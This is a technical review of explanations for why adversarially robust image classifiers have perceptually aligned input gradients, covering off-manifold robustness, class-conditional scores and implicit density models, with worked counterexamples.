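# Why robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients: off-manifold robustness, score matching and rival explanations

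## Input gradients, robust training and the resemblance to be explained

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Neural networks do this well, but an attacker can make an ordinary one confidently wrong by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. From about 2017 they had training methods that made networks measurably more resistant to these alterations. The methods also had an unintended effect on the network's input gradient, which is the derivative of its output with respect to every pixel. When displayed as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary network looks like static, while that of a robust network often shows the outline of the object or features of a class. The name for this, perceptually aligned gradients, comes from *Are Perceptually-Aligned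 Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). Several explanations have been proposed, and they do not all agree.

### Logits, gradients and robust training

Write an image as a vector x with one entry per pixel and colour channel. For the 32-by-32 colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, that makes 3,072 entries. The network computes one raw number per class, the logits z₁(x), …, z_C(x), and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

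p(i|x) = exp z_i(x) / Σ_j exp z_j(x)

Training ordinarily minimises the cross-entropy loss L(x, y) = −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label.

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a network's output with respect to the entries of x, with the weights held fixed. It has the same shape as the image, which is why one can look at it. There is a choice of output, though. The logit gradient ∇z_i is the derivative of one class's logit. The posterior gradient ∇log p(i|x) is the derivative of the log-probability after the softmax, and differentiating the formula above shows how they are related:

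∇log p(i|x) = ∇z_i(x) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇z_j(x)

The log-posterior gradient of a class is its logit gradient minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Any term shared by all the logits therefore cancels. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the negative of the correct class's log-posterior gradient.

Robust training means any training that makes the outputs less sensitive to perturbations of the input. Three kinds recur in the literature.

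In adversarial training the network learns from the worst perturbed version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and ε for the largest perturbation allowed. Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. It starts near the image and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back inside the ball of radius ε after each step. An ordinary training step then updates the weights using the perturbed image. The search isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images, the final losses were close together.

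Gradient-norm regularisation adds a penalty to the loss instead:

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

Penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input goes back to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) used it as a defence against adversarial examples in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. A common variant penalises the gradient of the network's output instead.

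The last kind uses Gaussian noise η with variance σ² in every entry. One can train on noisy images, minimising E[L(x + η, y)], or average the trained network's outputs over noisy copies of the input, f̂(x) = E[f(x + η)]. The averaging is called randomised smoothing, and it is useful because it guarantees that the predicted class stays constant within a certain distance of x.

For small perturbations, these methods are more similar than they look. To first order, L(x + δ, y) is L(x, y) plus the inner product of δ with the loss gradient, so the worst δ of length ε adds ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training with a small budget (in the Euclidean norm) therefore acts much like a penalty on the gradient's length. Likewise, for a single output f, the mean square of f(x + η) − f(x) is about σ²‖∇ₓf‖². The gradients' perceptual alignment is puzzling because none of the perturbation terms refers to what images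 look like. A step of length ε is equally admissible whether it leads towards another realistic photograph or into static.

### Three observations under one name

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" covers several different findings. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguished three of them in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, and the distinction is worth keeping because an explanation of one may not explain the others.

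The gradient at a natural image can highlight relevant pixels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed loss gradients for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise. In the adversarially trained networks, the large entries followed edges and other visible features of the image. Tsipras and colleagues only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier work had needed additional techniques to make gradients legible. They described the experiments as only exploratory.

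Before Tsipras and colleagues, Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported smoother, more intelligible gradients from networks trained with a gradient penalty on images of digits, street numbers and letters. Their adversarially trained networks, however, showed only a slight improvement. They had trained against a one-step attack and mixed in the loss on clean images, while Tsipras and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the procedures called "robust training" differ in how much they improve gradients.

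The resemblance also appears in gradient ascent, which changes an image step by step along the input gradient to raise the output for a chosen class. This adds grain on an ordinary network, but produces a recognisable instance of the class on a robust one. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a method for generating images. They fitted a normal distribution to the training images of a class, drew a blurry seed x₀ from it, and minimised L(x′, y) over all x′ within a fixed distance of x₀. With small changes to the objective, they used the same classifier to fill in missing regions and turn sketches into pictures. Kaur and colleagues found that ascent on smoothed networks has a similar result, so adversarial training is not the only way to get this effect.

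On ImageNet, the images Santurkar and colleagues generated reached an Inception Score of 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. The distance deserves more trust here, because the Inception Score is higher for images that another classifier labels with confidence, and, as Santurkar and colleagues pointed out, their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which are known to transfer between networks. The ImageNet network that produced the images was only 45% accurate, so a network can draw a class without classifying well. Ascent brings out whatever the classifier depends on, which need not be the object. When they trained one kind of robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, for example, ascent altered the background rather than the animal.

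The figures are now outdated as image-generation results, but the gradients were still useful in later work. For example, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) used a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by repeated denoising.

There is also limited evidence from human subjects. In a pilot study, Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. With the gradient-regularised network, subjects judged the attacker's target the most plausible label for 16.4% of the MNIST images, against 2.0% for an undefended network. On street numbers, under a different attack, the gap was narrower (46.3% against 40.0%). The differences in how often subjects found the network's mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

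The remaining observation concerns averaging. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the logit gradient of an ordinary network, which they called a sensitivity map, and averaged it over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇z_i(x + η_k), k = 1, …, n

Averaging the maps from about 50 noisy copies of an image, with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, gave a visibly cleaner map that lined up better with the object. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the raw derivatives fluctuate sharply at small scales, and showed one example where the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely as the image changed imperceptibly.

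The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the SmoothGrad map estimates the input gradient of a different function, the logit averaged over noise. That function varies less from point to point, which is why SmoothGrad is grouped here with robust training even though it leaves the network's weights and vulnerability unchanged. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise during training sharpened the maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. They judged the maps by eye and acknowledged how much display choices matter. On ImageNet they took absolute values and capped the largest entries, because without the cap a map could come out almost entirely black.

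The literature does not distinguish between the derivative at one natural image, a long path that may move away from natural images, and the derivative of a smoothed function. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad define alignment as a property of the gradients but test for it with large targeted attacks, which are a form of gradient ascent. They also call alignment a qualitative trait with no metric, and note that countless directions could be meaningful changes towards a class. An earlier review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), cautioned that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rest mostly on visualisations.

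A legible gradient does not make a network human-like in general. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial robustness does not always go together with representational alignment, a broader notion that compares a model's internal representations with those of people.

### Manifold, tangent space and score

To explain the resemblance one first has to say what the gradient resembles, and there are two main candidates.

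One is geometric. Almost every setting of 3,072 pixel values is static, and natural images occupy a thin part of the space. The usual idealisation is that they lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth surface of some dimension k much smaller than the number d of entries. At each point x of the surface there is a tangent space, the flat k-dimensional space of directions in which one can move while staying on the surface to first order. Let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto it. Every input gradient then splits into two orthogonal parts:

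∇f = P∇f + (I − P)∇f

The first part measures sensitivity to changes that lead to other plausible images, and the second measures sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold. Nobody knows the true manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues approximated it for CIFAR-10 by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, with k = 128. On this view, a gradient looks like an image because it lies in the tangent space.

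The other candidate is probabilistic. If the images have a density p(x), its score is ∇log p(x), which points in the direction that increases the density fastest. The class-conditional score ∇log p(x|i) uses only the density of class i. (Many papers on classifiers use "class score" for what this report calls a logit, which is a different quantity.) For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the score is (μ − x)/v, which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it.

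The two candidates conflict if all images lie exactly on a thin surface, because the density off the surface is then zero and its score there does not exist. The usual fix is to add a little Gaussian noise to the data, which spreads the density over the whole space. The definition of the score then includes the noise level, and scores at different levels can look quite different.

### What the gradient of an ideal classifier would be

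The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that outputs the true probability of each class given the image. No one has it for photographs, but its input gradient follows from Bayes' rule. Write π_i for the frequency of class i. Then

log p(i|x) = log p(x|i) + log π_i − log p(x), with p(x) = Σ_j π_j p(x|j)

Differentiate with respect to x. The class frequency is a constant and drops out. For the last term,

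∇log p(x) = Σ_j π_j ∇p(x|j) / p(x) = Σ_j p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

because ∇p(x|j) equals p(x|j)∇log p(x|j), and π_j p(x|j)/p(x) is p(j|x). Hence

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The posterior gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is the score of the class minus the probability-weighted average of all the class scores. Srinivas and colleagues use this form, while Ganz and colleagues write the same identity as the conditional score minus the unconditional score. The first form matches the softmax formula for networks, with class-conditional scores in place of logit gradients, which is why people are tempted to read logits as log-densities.

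The subtraction leaves only the differences between the classes, so the ideal posterior gradient is not a score.

A constructed example, which appears in none of the papers, makes the difference concrete. Let an input have three coordinates (a, b, c), and let there be two equally frequent classes, + and −. The coordinate a is normal with variance 1 around +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The coordinate b is standard normal in both, and c is always 0. In the vocabulary of the field a is the signal, the part that carries information about the label, and b is a distractor, a part that varies but is independent of the label. The data manifold is the plane c = 0, and its tangent space consists of all directions with no c component. Now add independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate. The class-conditional scores are

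(−(a ∓ 2)/(1 + s²), −b/(1 + s²), −c/s²)

with the minus sign for class +. The log-odds, log p(+|x) − log p(−|x), come to 4a/(1 + s²), so their gradient is

(4/(1 + s²), 0, 0)

At s² = 0.25, the point (2, 1, 0), a typical member of class +, has a class-conditional score of (0, −0.8, 0) and a log-odds gradient of (3.2, 0, 0). These vectors are orthogonal. If a were the shape of an animal and b the brightness of the grass behind it, a picture of the score would show only the grass, and a picture of the log-odds gradient would show only the animal. But both vectors lie in the tangent space, so they pass the geometric test equally well.

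The posterior gradient at this point also lies along a, but it is tiny, about (0.005, 0, 0), because the classifier is already 99.8% certain and the softmax is nearly flat there.

The score and the gradient of the log-odds are exactly orthogonal only where a = 2. At (3, 1, 0) the score is (−0.8, −0.8, 0), which points back towards the class mean, while the log-odds still rise as a grows. Following the score would lead to the most typical member of the class, whereas following the log-odds would produce an ever more exaggerated one. At c = 0.1, the c component of the score is −0.4 when s² = 0.25 and −10 when s² = 0.01, so less noise means a stronger pull back to the manifold. This component is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the log-odds.

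### The accounts on offer

Five accounts try to explain why robust training produces perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to directions off the data manifold, which leaves the gradient in the tangent space, where image-like directions are. A more specific claim is that the logit gradients of a robust network approximate the class-conditional score. The energy-based account treats the logits as unnormalised log-densities, so the classifier contains an implicit density model of images, and gradient ascent moves towards images with high density under that model. The fourth account starts from Gaussian noise. The best possible denoiser, which estimates a clean image from a noisy one, gives the score of the noisy data, and training or averaging with noise may bring a classifier's gradients closer to that score. The fifth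 account does not require a density. For a linear classifier without an offset, the distance from an image to the decision boundary equals the absolute value of the image's inner product with the normalised gradient, so pushing the boundary further from a given image forces the gradient to line up with that image.

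## Robustness off the data manifold as the explanation

The idea that robust training moves gradients onto the data manifold predates the off-manifold robustness account. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposed it as a hypothesis about adversarial training. An adversarial example is the image plus a step along the loss gradient, so if robust training brings these examples closer to the manifold, the gradient should look more like an image. The paper estimated distances to the manifold with a generative model fitted to each dataset, and found that adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer than those for ordinary ones. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measured the gradients directly and found that the fraction in the tangent space was 0.68 for an adversarially trained network and 0.31 for an ordinary one.

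Srinivas and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, proposed an explanation for the observation. They connected the direction of the gradient to the network's behaviour under noise and argued that the relevant surface is only the part of the data manifold that separates the classes.

### Two ratios that coincide

Take a single output f of a classifier, a point x on the data manifold, and the matrix P that projects onto the tangent space at x. Let u be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry, and let u_off = (I − P)u be the part of it that is orthogonal to the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues call f ρ₁-off-manifold robust if

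E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

The denominator is the mean squared change in the output under all the noise, and the numerator is the change under only the noise that leads off the manifold. Because the definition is relative, a network with a small ρ₁ may still be very sensitive overall, as long as little of that sensitivity comes from directions off the manifold.

Their definition of on-manifold gradient alignment concerns the gradient alone. The gradient of f is ρ₂-aligned if

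‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

A ratio of 0 means the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, and a ratio of 1 means it is orthogonal to that space.

The first theorem of Srinivas and colleagues is that the two ratios are equal as σ goes to zero. Write g for ∇f(x) and suppose it isn't zero. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the inner product gᵀu. The entries of u are independent and have variance σ², so E[uuᵀ] = σ²I and

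E[(gᵀu)²] = gᵀ E[uuᵀ] g = σ²‖g‖²

The covariance of u_off is σ²(I − P)(I − P)ᵀ, which for an orthogonal projection is just σ²(I − P). Therefore

E[(gᵀu_off)²] = σ² gᵀ(I − P)g = σ²‖(I − P)g‖²

Dividing the second result by the first cancels σ² and leaves ‖(I − P)g‖²/‖g‖², which is the alignment ratio.

For example, suppose the part of the gradient in the tangent space has length 3 and the orthogonal part has length 4. The whole gradient has length 5, and the alignment ratio is 16/25, or 0.64. With σ = 0.01, the off-manifold noise changes the output by 0.0016 in mean square and the full noise changes it by 0.0025, so the ratio of the two is also 0.64.

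The algebra works for any differentiable function, robustly trained or not, so the theorem shows only that being insensitive off the manifold and having gradients tangent to it are, to first order, the same property. To explain why robust networks have tangent gradients, the account needs a separate reason why they become off-manifold robust. It also has to explain why a tangent gradient should look meaningful to a person.

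The identity can also break down quickly as the noise grows. Srinivas and colleagues mention the curvature of the manifold, since a larger step might cross the manifold at another point. The function's curvature also matters. Let the manifold be the a axis in a plane with coordinates (a, c), and let f = a + 10c². At the origin the gradient is (1, 0), which is perfectly aligned with the manifold. But noise with σ = 0.1 gives a mean squared change of 300σ⁴ = 0.03 off the manifold and 0.04 in total, so ρ₁ is 0.75. A network's gradient can therefore lie in the manifold's tangent space even when off-manifold perturbations of a realistic size change its output substantially.

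### Signal, distractor and the Bayes-optimal classifier

A gradient in the tangent space could still show the wrong thing. Replacing the sofa behind a cat with another sofa gives an equally plausible photograph, so directions that alter only the sofa are tangent to the data manifold, though they have nothing to do with cats. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate each image into signal and distractor by means of a mask m(x), a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per pixel value. The signal is x ⊙ m(x), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the distractor is x ⊙ (1 − m(x)). The distractor must have the same distribution in every class:

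p(x ⊙ (1 − m) | y) = p(x ⊙ (1 − m))

Many masks may satisfy this. The definition picks the sparsest one, which keeps the fewest pixels as signal on average.

"Signal" here means whatever in the image carries information about the label, which can include more than the object. If the cats in a dataset are mostly indoors and the dogs outdoors, the sofa is part of the signal. Some datasets have no distractor at all. Srinivas and colleagues give the examples of ordinary MNIST, where the background is zero and the whole digit is informative, and large collections of varied classes, where almost any background is informative about the class. They add that defining the signal in terms of subspaces instead of pixels might avoid some of these cases.

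Srinivas and colleagues then ask what the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier looks like. If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, the question has no single answer, because the data do not determine the classifier's behaviour off that surface. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives a simple example in which the data vary in only k of d coordinates. A linear classifier with the right weights on those k is then Bayes-optimal whatever its weights on the others, and some of these classifiers are easy to attack. Srinivas and colleagues remove the ambiguity in the usual way, by adding noise to the data.

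Their second theorem says that the input gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers lie on the signal manifold. (A gradient is a direction, so "lie on" means "are tangent to".) The proof starts from the identity derived earlier:

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

Srinivas and colleagues take every class-conditional score to be tangent to the data manifold "by definition", reasoning that the class distributions define the manifold. The posterior gradient is a weighted sum of these scores, so it is tangent too. They also argue that because the distractor is independent of the label, its part of the score is the same vector d(x) for every class. The probabilities sum to one, so the distractor's part of the posterior gradient is d(x) − Σ_j p(j|x) d(x) = 0, and only the signal pixels contribute.

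From here they move to two hypotheses, which carry the explanation from an ideal classifier to actual networks:

- The input gradients of a classifier are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.
- Robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

The hypothesis about robust models is the surprising one, because the training penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments for it, based on combining the penalty with the classification loss and on linear models, but they say their evidence is ultimately empirical.

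### Sensitivity on and off the manifold of CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using gradient-norm regularisation, Gaussian noise added to the images, or adversarial training under a Euclidean budget. They varied the strength of each method from almost nothing to far too much and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. To test a trained network, they drew a random vector and projected it onto either the tangent space, estimated with an autoencoder, or its orthogonal complement. They scaled the projection to a fixed size, added it to the image and measured how far the network's output vector moved.

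With little or no regularisation, perturbations off the manifold changed the output more than perturbations along it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily and dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant at first. When on-manifold sensitivity later began to fall too, accuracy dropped steeply. This happened with all three training methods. As regularisation increased, the gradients also became more similar to a diffusion model's estimate of the score, until the similarity peaked at intermediate strength.

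This is good evidence that robust training is selective in practice. If it had merely made the network less sensitive to everything, the curves would have fallen together. But the crossing of the curves is a weaker result than it looks, because the two perturbations have the same length while the spaces they come from differ greatly in dimension. The estimated tangent space has 128 dimensions, and its complement has 3,072 − 128 = 2,944. A random unit vector in the tangent space has a mean squared inner product of ‖Pg‖²/128 with the gradient, while in the complement the figure is ‖(I − P)g‖²/2,944. These are equal when the off-manifold share of the squared gradient is

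2,944 / 3,072 ≈ 0.96

So for small perturbations, the curves cross when ρ₁ is about 0.96, not 0.5, which is also the value of ρ₁ for a vector pointing in a random direction. For ρ₁ to fall to 0.5, a network would have to be about √23, or 4.8, times as sensitive to a perturbation along the manifold as to one of equal length off it. At the crossing, the gradient starts to favour the tangent space, but most of it may still lie outside.

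Other measurements also need to be compared with those for random vectors. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which compares loss gradients with the tangent space of an image generator, notes that even random vectors have a non-zero projection onto that space. Chance can also make vectors look off-manifold, which matters for *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). It reports that adversarial perturbations on synthetic data point almost straight off the manifold. With 500 orthogonal dimensions, 93% of the perturbations came within 10° of the space of orthogonal directions, but if the data surface has two dimensions, a random vector would typically be only about 4° from that space. The result with a single orthogonal dimension is stronger evidence, because 88% came within 10°, compared with fewer than 2% expected by chance.

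The CIFAR-10 experiment also tests a slightly different claim from the hypothesis, because the autoencoder estimates the tangent space of the whole image, including the background, while the hypothesis is about the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues tested this distinction separately by adding an irrelevant letter to each image of a handwritten digit. They found that the robust network was relatively less sensitive to noise on the letter.

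### Classes on separate surfaces

The theorem about Bayes-optimal classifiers has a gap in its proof. Srinivas and colleagues add noise so that the class densities exist off the manifold, but with noise the class-conditional scores are no longer tangent. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved nearly the opposite: as the noise shrinks, the score points towards the manifold, and they used this to estimate how many orthogonal directions there are. For data on a flat subspace, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) gives the orthogonal part of the score explicitly. If h is the variance of the noise, it is

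−(I − P)x / h

At any fixed point off the subspace, this grows without limit as h goes to zero.

If all the classes occupy the same subspace, the orthogonal part is identical for every class, and the subtraction in the posterior gradient removes it, just as the coordinate c dropped out of the log-odds in the introduction's three-coordinate example. The theorem's conclusion about tangency is therefore right in this case, though for a different reason from the one in the proof. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) also supports the hypothesis about robust models in this case. It shows that when the data lie in one shared subspace, any classifier can be made to ignore the coordinates off that subspace without increasing its error under attack, though this doesn't prove that training finds such a classifier.

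Things go wrong when the classes lie on different surfaces. Consider a constructed example with two equally frequent classes in a plane, one on the line x₂ = +1 and the other on x₂ = −1. Let the distribution along x₁ be the same for both, and add Gaussian noise of variance s². The terms in x₁ cancel, and the log-odds are

[(x₂ + 1)² − (x₂ − 1)²] / 2s² = 2x₂/s²

The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is (0, 2/s²), and the posterior gradient is a multiple of it. Both lines run along x₁, so the classifier's gradient is orthogonal to the data manifold and its alignment ratio is 1, the worst possible value. Sharing tangent directions is therefore not enough. The classes have to share the surface itself, or at least have scores whose orthogonal parts cancel.

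The classifier in this example is also as robust as the data allow. Its boundary, x₂ = 0, is at distance 1 from each line, and since the lines are 2 apart, no boundary can be further from both. A classifier insensitive to changes off the manifold would depend only on x₁ and would do no better than guessing.

Part of the theorem is defensible. Under the mask definition, x₁ is the distractor and x₂ is the signal, and the gradient lies entirely on the signal. But once the mask has removed x₁, the clean signal consists of two isolated points, which have no tangent directions. "The gradient lies on the signal manifold" can then only mean that the gradient is zero on the distractor pixels. That may be all that perceptual alignment requires, but it doesn't imply robustness off the data manifold, which the CIFAR-10 experiment measured.

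Separate surfaces are a reasonable model of photographs. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports, as the main finding, that images of one class seem to share a common support, disconnected from the supports of other classes. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) bases its theory of robustness on this model, with one manifold per class and the best decision boundary as far as possible from all of them. The shortest path from such a boundary to a smooth surface without edges meets the surface at a right angle, so a good robust classifier should be sensitive in at least some directions orthogonal to the surface.

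In the example of the lines, moving in the orthogonal direction turns a member of one class into a member of the other. For images, a step from the surface of cats towards the surface of dogs might well be recognisable to a person. If so, a gradient can be perceptually aligned without being tangent to the data manifold, and the link between geometry and appearance is looser than the account suggests.

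Whether a robustly trained classifier uses an orthogonal direction probably depends on how far apart the classes are along it. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) analyses a Gaussian model in which the difference between the class means has a part outside the main subspace, spread thinly over many coordinates. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses this part, and an attacker can exploit this to raise its error rate to nearly one half. A classifier that first projects the data onto the main subspace stays robust. It is insensitive to changes off the subspace, as Srinivas and colleagues would predict, but the Bayes-optimal classifier isn't. In the parallel-lines example, the robust and Bayes-optimal classifiers both depend on the orthogonal direction, because the gap between the lines is wide enough to survive any attack with a budget below 1. The attack budget therefore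 limits which orthogonal differences a robust classifier can use, and the Bayes-optimal classifier may not use the same ones.

### A distractor that the optimal classifier uses

The argument that the distractor part of the gradient vanishes has a separate problem. It requires the distractor part of the score to be the same for every class, but the definition guarantees only that the distractor's marginal distribution is the same for every class. This is not enough if the distractor is correlated with the signal.

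*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) has a two-pixel example. A quantity z carries the information about the target, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with it. The pixels are

x₁ = z + ε, x₂ = ε

For example, x₁ could be a pixel on an object, x₂ a pixel on the wall behind it, and ε the lighting in the room. The wall pixel alone carries no information about the object, but recovering z requires subtracting the lighting. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1), and the gradient is as large on the wall as on the object. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes the same point about classification, where the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier gives non-zero weight to a variable that is independent of the label.

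By the mask definition of Srinivas and colleagues, x₂ is a distractor, since it is independent of the label and the sparsest admissible mask keeps only x₁. Their theorem would make the gradient zero there. To see where the proof fails, let z equal the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise of variance v, and let ε be Gaussian with variance w. The x₂ component of the class-conditional score is

(x₁ − x₂ − y)/v − x₂/w

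It contains the label y, so it differs between the classes and doesn't cancel.

A stricter definition repairs this. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, also use masks to divide images into signal and distractor, but they require the signal alone to give the same class probabilities as the full image, p(y|x) = p(y|x ⊙ m). In the two-pixel example, the mask must then keep both pixels, so no distractor remains. But this condition makes the theorem nearly trivial, because if the class probabilities don't depend on certain pixels, their derivatives with respect to those pixels are zero almost by definition, at least while the mask stays fixed.

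In photographs, lighting, camera colour balance and blur affect the object and the background together, so the background could plausibly help a robust classifier identify the object. The classifier's gradient would then highlight regions that a person might call irrelevant, but this would not make it a worse classifier.

### Acknowledged limits and later uses

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They have no rigorous theoretical explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, though they suspect that simplifying assumptions about the model would make one possible. They also couldn't compare gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, so they used the score from a diffusion model as a stand-in. They justify this on the grounds that both lie on the same data manifold, but two vectors in the same tangent space can still be orthogonal, as the score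 and the log-odds gradient were in the introduction's example.

Recent papers have relied on the account more than they have tested it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest meaningful change that would alter a classifier's decision, and gives the account as one reason for measuring distances between images with the internal features of robust networks. It also cites earlier findings that a generative model can produce adversarial examples on the data manifold, which are plausible images that still fool a classifier. A classifier can therefore go wrong along tangent directions too, so not every tangent gradient is meaningful.

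Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, use the account to suggest why robust networks might leak private data. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a trained network searches the outputs of an image generator for images the network assigns to a private class, such as one person's face. The search can move only along the generator's manifold. Smith and colleagues conjecture that if a network's gradients concentrate on meaningful directions along the manifold, the network will be harder to fool and easier to invert. They distinguish the generator's manifold from the signal manifold of Srinivas and colleagues.

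Smith and colleagues' results fit the conjecture but don't rule out other explanations. An earlier regression had predicted leakage from accuracy with and without attack. It explained little of the variation among defences and training methods outside the set it was fitted to (a pseudo-R² of 0.317), but much more once they had improved the reconstruction attack and judged the reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier (0.740). For one adversarially trained network, an ordinary classifier matched 43.0% of the reconstructions to the right person, while the adversarially trained classifier matched 90.1% of the same images. This indicates that robust networks expose features that other robust networks recognise. However, the regression predicts leakage from robustness, not from the direction of the gradient, so it can't show that off-manifold insensitivity is the cause.

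The results most in tension with this explanation come from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They used gradient ascent from random noise to sample the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas the natural images of a class have an estimated dimension of only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks' sets remained far from the natural images. Samples began to match human perception only for the few classes whose sets had the lowest dimension.

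Strong enough off-manifold insensitivity would make this mismatch worse. If a network's output didn't change when an image moved off the manifold, the network would stay confident as a picture of a cat turned into noise, and its set of confident inputs would extend in every direction orthogonal to the manifold. For that set to shrink towards the natural images, confidence has to fall as the input leaves the manifold, which is a form of off-manifold sensitivity. The two findings are compatible because they concern different distances from the data. Srinivas and colleagues perturbed natural images slightly, while Salvatore and colleagues sampled the whole space. But gradient ascent can travel a long way from any natural image, and insensitivity near the data doesn't explain why the path should end in a recognisable picture.

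## Robust gradients as estimates of the class-conditional score

Gradient ascent would be easier to explain if a robust network's gradients approximated the class-conditional score, because following the score leads towards typical images of the class, even from far off the data manifold.

Two papers make similar claims about different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, treat the logit gradients as the scores of a density model inside the classifier, and argue that these gradients look meaningful when that model fits the data. Srinivas is also the first author of the off-manifold account. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that adversarial training moves the gradient of the predicted class probability towards the gradient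 of the true probability. This target is a difference between scores, so it omits whatever the classes have in common.

### Logits as log-densities

The softmax has the same form as Bayes' rule. Define a joint density over images and classes by

p_θ(x, i) = exp z_i(x) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total equal one. Dividing by the sum over classes cancels Z and leaves the softmax probability p_θ(i|x). Every softmax classifier therefore defines a density over images as well, at least on paper. Srinivas and Fleuret call p_θ(x|i) the implicit density model. Its normalising constant does not depend on x, so

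∇log p_θ(x|i) = ∇z_i(x)

and the logit gradient is exactly the score of the implicit density model. Nobody can compute Z for thousands of pixels, but the score doesn't need it, which is one reason generative models often work with scores. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the score also determines the density up to a constant, because integrating it along a line between two images gives the difference in their log-densities. If a network's logit gradients equalled the true class-conditional score everywhere, the network would contain a complete model of how images of each class are distributed.

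The identity is true by definition, even for an untrained network, but the claim that the implicit density resembles the true class-conditional density needs evidence. Training on labels alone gives no obvious reason to expect this, because adding the same function of x to every logit changes the implicit density but not the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that a closer match between the two densities makes gradients more structured and more informative.

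They were mainly trying to explain ordinary networks, whose gradients already carry some information about which pixels matter. Their claim about robust networks was a conjecture, based on the observation that adversarial training and density fitting both restrict the local shape of the function and have similar visible effects. They left the proof to future work.

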